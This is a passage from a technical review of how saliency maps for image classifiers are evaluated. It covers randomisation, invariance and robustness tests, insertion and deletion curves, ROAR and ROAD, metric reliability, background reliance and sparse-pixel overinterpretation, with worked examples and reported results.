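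That conclusion is reasonable, but the test was easy to pass. Grad-CAM takes its feature maps from the stage that Ahmed and Syfullah randomised, so a large change was likely. The collapse also doesn't show that the hand drives the predictions; they rely on insertion and deletion curves for that. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) similarly randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and, citing Binder and colleagues, treats the result as a complementary diagnostic.

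To test SEAMS, Trędowicz and colleagues randomised every weight in the model and repeated the whole optimisation on 100 ImageNet photographs. The old and new masks shared 4.2 per cent of their combined area. This low overlap is not decisive evidence that the masks depend on the weights, because two unrelated masks that each covered a tenth of an image would overlap by only about 5 per cent. The correlation between the masks was 0.278, so some of the pattern probably comes from the image or the procedure.

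### Changes that should leave the map alone

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the opposite requirement with two networks that give identical outputs. The first reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second reads the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and a change in the constants of its first layer cancels the shift. If a unit computes w·x + b and the shift is m, the new constant is b − w·m, because

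w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Suppose w = 2, x = 0.8 and b = 0, so the output is 1.6. After the shift, x is −0.2 and b is 2, so the output is still 1.6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1.6 to −0.4.

The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and relevance propagation produced different ones. Integrated gradients produced identical maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value, but not when it was zero, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. SmoothGrad produced identical maps only when the method it averaged did. When the shift varied from pixel to pixel, integrated gradients produced different maps even with the darkest-value baseline.

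Kindermans and colleagues regard this as unreliability. For integrated gradients, the failure can also be described as an unnoticed change in what the image is compared with. If the user shifts the baseline together with the image, the difference between them stays the same and so does the map. This is still a practical risk, because software that uses zero as the default baseline may compare the photograph with black, grey or white, depending on how someone prepared the data. Guided backpropagation passes the invariance test, but a blank map would too, so passing is not enough to show that a method is reliable.

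Small changes to the image itself can have large effects. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found pairs of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images that look the same to a person and receive the same label, but have very different maps. This happened with gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They relate it to curvature, meaning how fast the derivatives themselves change. For example, let

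f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 50x₂².

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 1, and its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. Raising x₂ to 0.01 changes the output only to 1.005, but the derivative with respect to x₂ rises to 1, so the two inputs now look equally important.

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for changes that damage the maps, so their examples are not typical of everyday noise. But *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that random noise on a handwritten digit could also alter the maps considerably while barely changing the predicted probability. LIME was the most affected, probably because it scores only a few superpixels. People can also manipulate maps deliberately.

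Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, used changes that occur in ordinary photographs, such as flips, small rotations and differences in contrast or colour. They trained the networks on images altered in the same ways. If the prediction stays the same, the map of a flipped photograph should match the original map once it is flipped back. Their consistency score is the average SSIM between such pairs. Their sensitivity score is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction changes, either because of the alteration or because they substituted an earlier version of the network saved during training. COSE combines the two scores as

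2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity).

A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. Noise may raise sensitivity, but it lowers consistency, so a noisy map is less likely to do well on COSE than on the original randomisation test. Of the seven methods tested, Grad-CAM did best overall, although its maps varied too little on datasets of similar classes, such as bird species. Its coarse grid probably helps, because shifting the photograph slightly barely changes a blurry map.

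### Unstable method or unstable model

Daroya and colleagues found higher average COSE scores on transformers than on convolutional networks for every method. The more recent *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports less uniform results, using a score that rises as maps become less stable. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses second derivatives, scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. On Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as ordinary Grad-CAM. Attention rollout scored only 0.090 on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat.

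Comparing methods on the same network shows that some instability comes from the method. Wróbel and colleagues rotated an image by 5 degrees and shifted it by 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically. On the same transformer, the AttnLRP maps became inconsistent, while DAVE kept highlighting the same features. DAVE has an advantage in this comparison because it averages over rotated copies of the image.

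The reverse experiment suggests that the instability comes from the network. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained vision transformers to rely on the same evidence before and after geometric changes to the image. The training nearly doubled the stability score of the maps on ViT-B/16 (0.14 before, 0.27 after) and raised it by about half on the larger ViT-L/16 (0.15 before, 0.23 after), with a small loss of accuracy. This suggests that an ordinary transformer may use different parts of a photograph and its mirror image, even when it gives both the same label. That is quite possible when a picture contains several sets of regions that are each sufficient for the prediction, and a stable map would then hide a real change in what the network uses.

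For a single photograph, masking can help to show whether a change in the map comes from the method or the network. Suppose that flipping the husky picture moves the map's peak from the head to the body. If masking the head lowers the score by 0.3 in both versions and masking the body lowers it by 0.1 in both, the network's dependence on them hasn't changed, and the method is the likelier cause. If masking the head lowers the score much less after the flip, the network has changed what it relies on, at least when the masked area is filled in that way.

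## Tests that remove the highlighted pixels

The most widely used tests of saliency maps also mask parts of the image and measure how far the score falls. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the top ones should damage the prediction more than removing others. Insertion and deletion curves quantify this without human annotations. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used both in 2026, but warn that such tests are imperfect because they give the network images unlike any in its training data.

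### Two curves, two best rankings

The husky photograph shows that the two curves can disagree even when every measurement is exact. The table gives the husky score after each step for two orders that both start with the head.

| Order | Scores as regions appear | Mean insertion | Scores as regions disappear | Mean deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, snow | 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.767 | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.267 |
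| Head, snow, body | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.233 |

These means leave out the starting image, so they differ from the areas under the curves (0.63 and 0.40 for the first order), but the gaps between the two orders are the same either way. Of the six possible orders, the first scores best on insertion, where higher is better, and the second scores best on deletion, where lower is better, so no ranking of these regions can come first on both. This happens because, as with optimised masks, the best pair of regions to keep is not the best pair to hide.

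The names of the tests can also be misleading. If both curves use the same fill, inserting the most important regions first produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting the least important first. Trędowicz and colleagues call their test "pixel deletion", but they remove the least relevant pixels first and count a larger area as better, so it resembles an insertion test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the original curves as using different fills, with insertion starting from a blurred image and deletion setting pixels to zero.

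The two scores also conflict in real comparisons. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports both on 200 bird photographs, as percentages of the confidence on the full image. Grad-CAM had the best deletion score (9.1), while SOP had the best insertion score (93.8). B-cos ViT came second on deletion (14.7) but last of nine methods on insertion (36.9). Some of these methods are networks with built-in explanations, so the differences in score may come partly from the networks.

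### Removing pixels and retraining

A deletion curve may fall because the masked pixels carried the evidence, or because the fill made the image so strange that the network fails on it for other reasons. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7 per cent on those photographs to 0.5 per cent on the masked ones. But new networks trained on photographs masked in this way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information was still there.

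Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy on the altered test images, the better the map. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and included two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector, which ignore the original network. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after removing 90 per cent of the pixels.

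| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap (birds) | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The three basic methods did worse than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse when applied to the gradient or integrated gradients. The methods in the last two rows, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Like SmoothGrad, they combine gradient maps from noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them and VarGrad takes their variance.

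The poor result is partly due to the basic rankings putting pixels with strongly negative scores last, although these may matter as much as pixels with strongly positive scores. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the squared score instead, the three basic methods did slightly better than a random ranking, which is still a weak result for methods with full access to the network.

### Does ROAR test the model or the data?

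ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, but the maps describe the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the score therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. When those features are redundant, ROAR can give a faithful map a bad score. In the dataset of side-by-side copies, for example, a faithful map of a network that uses only the left copy would highlight that copy. If we remove it and retrain, the new network can learn from the right copy, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores badly.

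Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network differs from the original, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. They add that testing several levels of removal should reveal the point where the last redundant copy of that information disappears.

They also defend retraining with an artificial example, though it can also be read as an argument against it. Each data point has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, removing these 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

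However, all 16 features share a source of noise. A linear model fitted to them will generally use the 12 uninformative features as suppressor variables, to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model depends on these 12 features, so a faithful attribution should give them some credit. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four features that remain. The test without retraining was therefore a reasonable measure of what the model depends on, while ROAR correctly identified which features in the data are informative.

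*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map can get a better ROAR score without containing more information about the model. In its counterexample, each image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets the best possible score, because removing that pixel leaves the retrained network nothing from which to predict the label. The map gets this score even if the network being explained relies on the second pixel.

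To test whether this happens in practice, they blurred the maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On bird photographs, covering 90 per cent of the image with one randomly placed rectangle lowered accuracy to 5.3 per cent, while removing 90 per cent of the pixels at random left it at 62.0 per cent. Both removals were made without any knowledge of the network, but scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels from which a new network can recover the picture.

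*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same tendency on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's maps closed a small gap to Grad-CAM. This tendency may also partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

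### ROAD and the shape of the mask

A retrained network can also learn from the mask itself. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of the picture. A good map highlights the object, so the test covers it with a grey patch. The retrained network can still get the answer from the patch's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with an identity from information theory:

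I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, C is the class, M is the shape of the mask and x′ is the image after filling. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels the second only if the network can't infer the mask from the filled image. With a single fill colour it can, so the third term is close to zero and the mask's shape still leaks information about the class.

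They measured the leak by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with the masks from one smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on full images.

The leak may help to explain why the order of two methods reversed when Hooker and colleagues ran the opposite test, training networks on only the top-ranked pixels. Using the top 10 per cent of pixels in the bird photographs, networks reached 62.6 per cent accuracy with integrated gradients and 55.3 per cent with SmoothGrad-Squared, although SmoothGrad-Squared had easily won the removal test. Scattered pixels that trace a bird's outline could reveal the species partly through their arrangement.

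Rong and colleagues hide the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the filled pixels by their exact averages. This test, called ROAD (remove and debias), doesn't retrain the network and took less than 1 per cent of ROAR's computing time.

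The new fill made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most relevant pixels first and then by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero with a fixed colour, but with the new fill it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal, which is the argument for skipping retraining.

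The eight methods were all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the agreement may not extend to methods that differ more. Consistent rankings can also share a bias. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. This is expected, because the same kind of fill rebuilt pictures well from scattered pixels in the tests of SEAMS.

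### How reliable the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a method from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods by their scores. Krippendorff's α compares the disagreement between these rankings with the disagreement expected by chance:

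α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance).

α is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the highest α for any removal test was 0.48 with an edge detector among the methods and 0.37 without it. Filling pixels with random colours instead of the dataset mean lowered these figures to 0.22 and 0.13.

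When α is low, a method's average score is little help in deciding which map to trust for a new photograph. The scores may still be correct, because different methods may be best for different images. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found higher α values, from 0.49 to 0.85 on ImageNet, for scores based on whether a map highlights the right pictures in a mosaic.

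In the tests by Tomsett and colleagues, the ranking of methods also reversed with the order of removal. Gradient times input did best when they removed the most relevant pixels first and filled them with the mean, and worst when they removed the least relevant first. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, was among the best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. It gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing sky or grass with the mean colour removes little information that the network uses. These results come from a single network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable, not as a general measurement.

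Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, extended the use of fake maps as a check. They scored nine real methods and three fakes (random noise, an edge detector and a centred blob) on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. No faithfulness score ranked all three fakes near the bottom for every network and dataset, and two removal tests gave random noise a good rank on ResNet-50.

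Changing the fill among black, white and two kinds of random values also changed the rankings. The rank correlation between some fills was below 0.2 in a test that removes single pixels, but it stayed above 0.85 in one that removes square patches. Removing larger pieces may therefore make the choice of fill matter less.

### A breast MRI study with four fills

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared four fills on a dataset of 1,022 MRI samples. Each sample shows one breast and is labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The researchers trained a vision transformer on 792 samples and evaluated seven attribution methods on the 116 test samples. Three of the fills replace patches with a brightness value. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patches out of the transformer's attention calculation. The table shows deletion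 scores for some of the methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.008, and the confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.176, and HiResCAM is also clearly better than random. A researcher who used only black patches could conclude that none of these maps is informative.

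All the scores under the black fill are close to one third. A three-class network would average about that if it gave every damaged scan the same output, so the black patches may be disrupting the network regardless of which ones the map selects. The value used for black was also far outside the brightness range of the test scans. When Poolpol and colleagues instead used the darkest value in each scan, Grad-CAM's lead was 0.153, nearly as large as with attention masking. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the extreme fill value rather than from filling patches in general.

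Poolpol and colleagues also argue that it is unfair to compare class-specific maps directly with maps that are the same for every class, such as attention rollout, because the deletion test tracks the classifier's confidence in one class. For a fairer comparison, they averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients.

Under attention masking, averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Gradient-weighted rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with ordinary attention rollout at 0.413. Much of the class-specific methods' lead therefore comes from information about which class to explain. But that information is part of what makes a map useful to someone who asks why the network predicted "malignant". The averaged versions serve only as a comparison, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim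 they are the best possible.

The network classified only 57 per cent of the test samples correctly and detected 53 per cent of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues correctly argue that a map can be faithful to a poor model, but they acknowledge that the ranking of methods may differ for a stronger model. They tested only one task and one architecture, so the study is stronger evidence that the choice of fill matters than that Grad-CAM is the method to use.

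### Eleven methods on eleven datasets

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, made a broader comparison. It tested eleven attribution methods on ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base and the image part of CLIP, using ImageNet and ten medical datasets that included tissue slides, retinal images and CT scans. For each combination of network and dataset, the study ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. The measures included insertion, deletion, and the stability of the map under small changes to the image.

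No method ranked best for every network and image type. SmoothGrad had the best overall rank on ResNet-50 but was near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM led. Occlusion led on CLIP. On ResNet-50 alone, SmoothGrad ranked best for eye scans, guided backpropagation for skin images and the plain gradient for ultrasound. CLIP and ViT-Base have similar architectures but were trained on different tasks, so Kowsar and colleagues conclude that training, as well as architecture, affects the ranking. They recommend checking a method on the particular network and type of image before relying on it.

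The average ranks in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* are less reliable than they look. Two of the six measures have identical values throughout the detailed results, although their definitions differ, so the average in effect counts one measure twice. On several medical datasets, these two measures are exactly 0.500 for every method, so they don't distinguish between the methods. Some average ranks also differ between the main paper and its supplement. For example, Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is 2.67 in one and 4.50 in the other. Kowsar and colleagues used only correctly classified images, so the ranks can't be used to tell which method would help explain a mistake.

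The raw scores avoid the problem of averaging, but no method is best on all of them. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the eleven methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165, where lower is better). Kowsar and colleagues included a variant of integrated gradients that follows random paths as a lower bound. It had the worst insertion score (0.149), but its deletion score of 0.082 was half that of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's smooth maps reveal large connected pieces of an object, which helps the network recognise it. Deleting scattered pixels can quickly lower the network's confidence even when the map has not found the object.

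## Object and background: what classifiers use and what maps show

When a saliency map misses the object in a photograph, the map may be wrong, or the classifier may be using the background. Researchers can measure how much a classifier depends on the object and the background without using a saliency map, by altering one or the other and recording how the predictions change. They can then compare the maps with these measurements.

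### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) altered the object or the background in ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and fish. They cut out the objects with a segmentation program and pasted them onto other backgrounds or onto black. To get the background alone, they blacked out the object or covered the box around it with repeated strips of the surrounding scene. They avoided filling the gap with a generative model because it might add an insect to a flower.

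The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three ResNet-50 networks. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on about four times as many, and one on images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Random guessing would give 11.1 per cent.

| Test images | Ordinary photos | Four times as many | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8 | 89.9 | 71.3 |
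| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| Object on black | 63.2 | 84.1 | 74.9 |
| Background with the object's shape in black | 42.2 | 55.8 | 26.7 |
| Background with the box tiled over | 40.5 | 43.6 | 14.6 |

The tiled backgrounds contain no object, yet the network trained on ordinary photographs classified 40.5 per cent of them correctly. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered box, which roughly indicates the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black still classified 22.6 per cent of the tiled images correctly.

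Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by subtracting the accuracy on random-class backgrounds from the accuracy on same-class backgrounds. Both sets of images have the same rough cut edges, so this "background gap" mostly reflects the background's class. The gap was 20.2 percentage points for the network trained on ordinary photographs and 14.3 for the one with more data. For five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, it ranged from 6.0 to 13.6. Training on random backgrounds removed the gap, but accuracy on the original photographs was 12.7 points lower than after ordinary training.

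Xiao and colleagues also looked for the most damaging backgrounds, and for 87.5 per cent of objects they found at least one that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, so it does not measure how often a background misleads the network.

They then sorted the test photographs by whether the network was right on the whole photo, on the object against a random background, and on the tiled background:

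| Category | Whole photo | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | right | wrong | right |
| Object and background both required | right | wrong | wrong |
| Background misleading | wrong | right | wrong |
| Object and background misleading together | wrong | right | right |
| Background irrelevant | same result as for the object | right or wrong | right or wrong |

For the network trained on ordinary photographs, the background was required, alone or together with the object, in about 35 per cent of images and was misleading in about 3 per cent.

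The 35 per cent is probably too high. When the network misclassifies an object on a random background, it may have needed the original background, or the new one may have pushed it towards a wrong class. Cutting and pasting also lowers accuracy by itself, since accuracy fell by 12 points even when the new background came from an image of the same class.

The sorting also misses smaller effects. If a classifier predicts "husky" both with and without the snow, the sorting treats the snow as irrelevant, even if the snow lowers the probability by 0.1.

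### Adding noise to the object or its surroundings

If networks differ in how much they use the background, their saliency maps should differ too. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested this in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022). They used RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with a hand-drawn outline of every object. They added random noise to either the object or the background and measured how accurately networks classified the altered images. All the networks classified at least 90 per cent of the clean test images correctly.

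Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise in the object, or foreground, a_bg the accuracy with noise in the background, and ā the average of the two. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

RFS runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that noise in the object lowers accuracy more. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. If the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.7, the gap is 0.2 and the largest possible gap is 0.4, so RFS is 0.5. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is still 0.2 but the largest possible gap is 1, so RFS is 0.2.

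ResNets trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network, had the lowest RFS. SimCLR, a network that learns its features without class labels, had the next lowest. Filling the background with grey also reduced accuracy most in these two kinds of network, which makes it less likely that the ranking is a side effect of the noise. Results also varied by class. For ships and birds, noise in the background often reduced accuracy more than noise in the object.

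Moayeri and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps and measured how well the highlighted area matched the object's outline. The average match was similar across networks despite the large differences in RFS. The adversarially trained ResNets had a relatively high match, although background noise hurt them the most relative to foreground noise. The five measures of the match did not rank the networks consistently, and the comparison covers only Grad-CAM.

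The mismatch doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. Grad-CAM approximates how much each area contributes to the score of a clean image, while the noise test measures how well the prediction holds up when part of the image is corrupted. A network could get most of its "deer" score from the deer and still fail when the grass is replaced with noise. But someone who used these maps to choose the network least sensitive to backgrounds could easily choose the wrong one.

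The maps were more useful for finding suspicious features within a class. Moayeri and colleagues sorted images by the map's average score on the object minus its average score on the background. For the lowest-ranked images, the maps highlighted water around ships, and branches and feeders near birds. Ships and birds were also the two classes that the noise test had identified.

### Labelling core and spurious features

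An outline shows where the object is, but not which features a network has learned. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) label visual features as core or spurious. A core feature is always part of the object, while a spurious one tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, like the fingers in photographs of plasters.

Their procedure starts with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because neurons in the last layer before the logits of such networks often respond to things people can name. For each class, they multiply each neuron's average activation by its weight for that class. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the class's logit on average. They keep the five neurons that add the most for each class.

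Five online workers then judge each neuron. They see the five images that activate it most, heatmaps of where it responds, and copies of the images altered to activate it more. The feature counts as core if most workers say it belongs to the main object, and as spurious if most say it belongs to the background or a separate object.

The altered copies are needed because the area a heatmap highlights may contain several features. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Saliency maps have the same limitation.

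Singla and Feizi then extend the labels to other images without further human judgements. For each neuron, they take the 65 training images of the class that activate it most and use its heatmaps as soft outlines of the feature. Workers checked this method and found that it worked for 95 per cent of neurons. The first version covered 232 classes, and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended it to all 1,000. Workers labelled 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs as spurious. They found at least one spurious feature in 357 classes, and in 15 of those classes all five features were spurious.

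Researchers can use these outlines to test any classifier by adding noise to the core or spurious areas. For the class "drake", noise in any of the spurious areas lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40 per cent, while noise in any of the core areas lowered it by less than 5 per cent. Across four standard networks, Singla and Feizi found no significant difference between the average drop in accuracy from noise in core areas and that from noise in spurious areas.

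The counts of spurious features apply to the adversarially trained network that the neurons came from. Networks of that kind were the most sensitive to backgrounds in RIVAL10, so other classifiers may use fewer of these features, or different ones. The labels also record only where a feature lies. A feature outside the object may be a misleading shortcut or useful context that will still be present when someone uses the classifier.

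The best-known spurious cue is a caption crediting the photographer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a classifier that recognised horses partly by this source tag, which appeared in many of the horse pictures. Relevance propagation highlighted the tag. Removing it eliminated the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a car produced one. These tests confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag, as the map had suggested. The tag was easy to identify on the map because it was small, separate from the horse and readable.

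### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Image classifiers can make predictions from pixels that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images using the backward search from the Sufficient Input Subsets method. They kept the top 5 per cent, about 51 of the 1,024 pixels, and replaced the others with the average colour.

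A ResNet18 network classified 95.2 per cent of the full test images correctly and 94.8 per cent of the sparse ones. When the 5 per cent of pixels kept was chosen at random, its accuracy was 10.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. Four people averaged 19.2 per cent accuracy on 100 of the sparse images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful.

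On ImageNet, a faster search that follows the gradient found sets of pixels that gave an Inception v3 network at least 90 per cent confidence. These sets covered 9.1 per cent of the image on average, and many of their pixels lay along the border. The set for one pizza followed the plate and the table, and the set for a traffic light consisted of sky.

The location of the selected pixels depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster search tended to select pixels at the edges and the slower one found sets elsewhere, though both kinds of set were sufficient for the prediction. For one CIFAR-10 network, the slower search produced a cluster along the bottom border because of how it broke ties.

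It is less clear what these sets show about whole images. The network was not trained on images that were 95 per cent flat colour, and the search could choose from more than 10⁸⁶ possible sets of 51 pixels. The search kept the pixels that kept the network's confidence high, and the ResNet18 was slightly more confident on the sparse images than on the originals. Carter and colleagues distinguish this from an adversarial attack because the remaining pixels are unchanged, but choosing which pixels to replace is also a way of designing an input for one particular network.

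The sets also transferred poorly to other networks. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8 per cent of the first network's sparse images correctly. The figure was 29.2 per cent for a ResNet20 and 27.5 per cent for a VGG16. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns in CIFAR-10 predict the label and that each network learns its own. Transfer would also be poor if each search exploited one network's particular response to sparse images.

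Carter and colleagues' main argument against this second reading is a retraining experiment. New networks trained only on sparse images reached 95.0 per cent accuracy on sparse test images, and the training also worked when the new network's architecture differed from that of the network that chose the pixels. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10 per cent of the pixels reached 71.4 per cent, compared with about 77 per cent for the original network on whole images. They conclude that the sparse pixels contain real statistical patterns that carry over to new images.

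However, the retraining may suffer from the same leak as ROAR, where the shape of the mask reveals the class. The search picks pixels that support the first network's prediction, so their arrangement may reveal that prediction, and a new network could learn to use it. On sparse versions of corrupted test images, the first ResNet18 scored 75.2 per cent and the retrained ones 75.3 per cent, which is consistent with the new networks reproducing the first one's answers. Even scattered pixels carry some real information, since networks trained on a random 5 per cent of pixels reached 51.3 per cent on ordinary test images treated in the same way.

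The sparse sets are therefore good evidence that a few pixels are enough for the prediction when the rest of the image is filled that way, but they don't show that the network makes no use of the object in a whole photograph. In *Noise or Signal*, the network with the most training data correctly classified 84.1 per cent of objects on a black background, so it clearly used the objects. One could test whether the 51 pixels matter in the whole image by masking only those and checking whether the prediction changes.

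Carter and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10, the sufficient sets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This happened even though the networks were less confident on the misclassified images, which should make the sets larger. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, using ReX on ImageNet, found that the sets were larger for misclassified images. The two studies define sufficiency differently. Carter and colleagues require a fixed confidence, while ReX requires only the same top class, so set size is not yet a dependable warning sign of a mistake.

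### Scoring maps against the object's outline

Many papers evaluate saliency maps by comparing them with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. These localisation scores include the pointing game, which counts a map as a success if its highest score lies inside the object. The energy-based version measures the share of the map's total score that lies inside. Intersection over union (IoU) first turns the map into a highlighted area, for example everything above half the maximum, and then computes

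IoU = (area in both the highlight and the object) / (area in at least one of them).

The scores can rank maps differently. Suppose an object fills 40 of an image's 100 squares. A map that highlights 20 squares, all on the object, has an IoU of 20/40 = 0.5. A map that highlights the whole object and 20 squares of background has a higher IoU, 40/60 = 0.67, although a third of the squares it highlights are background.

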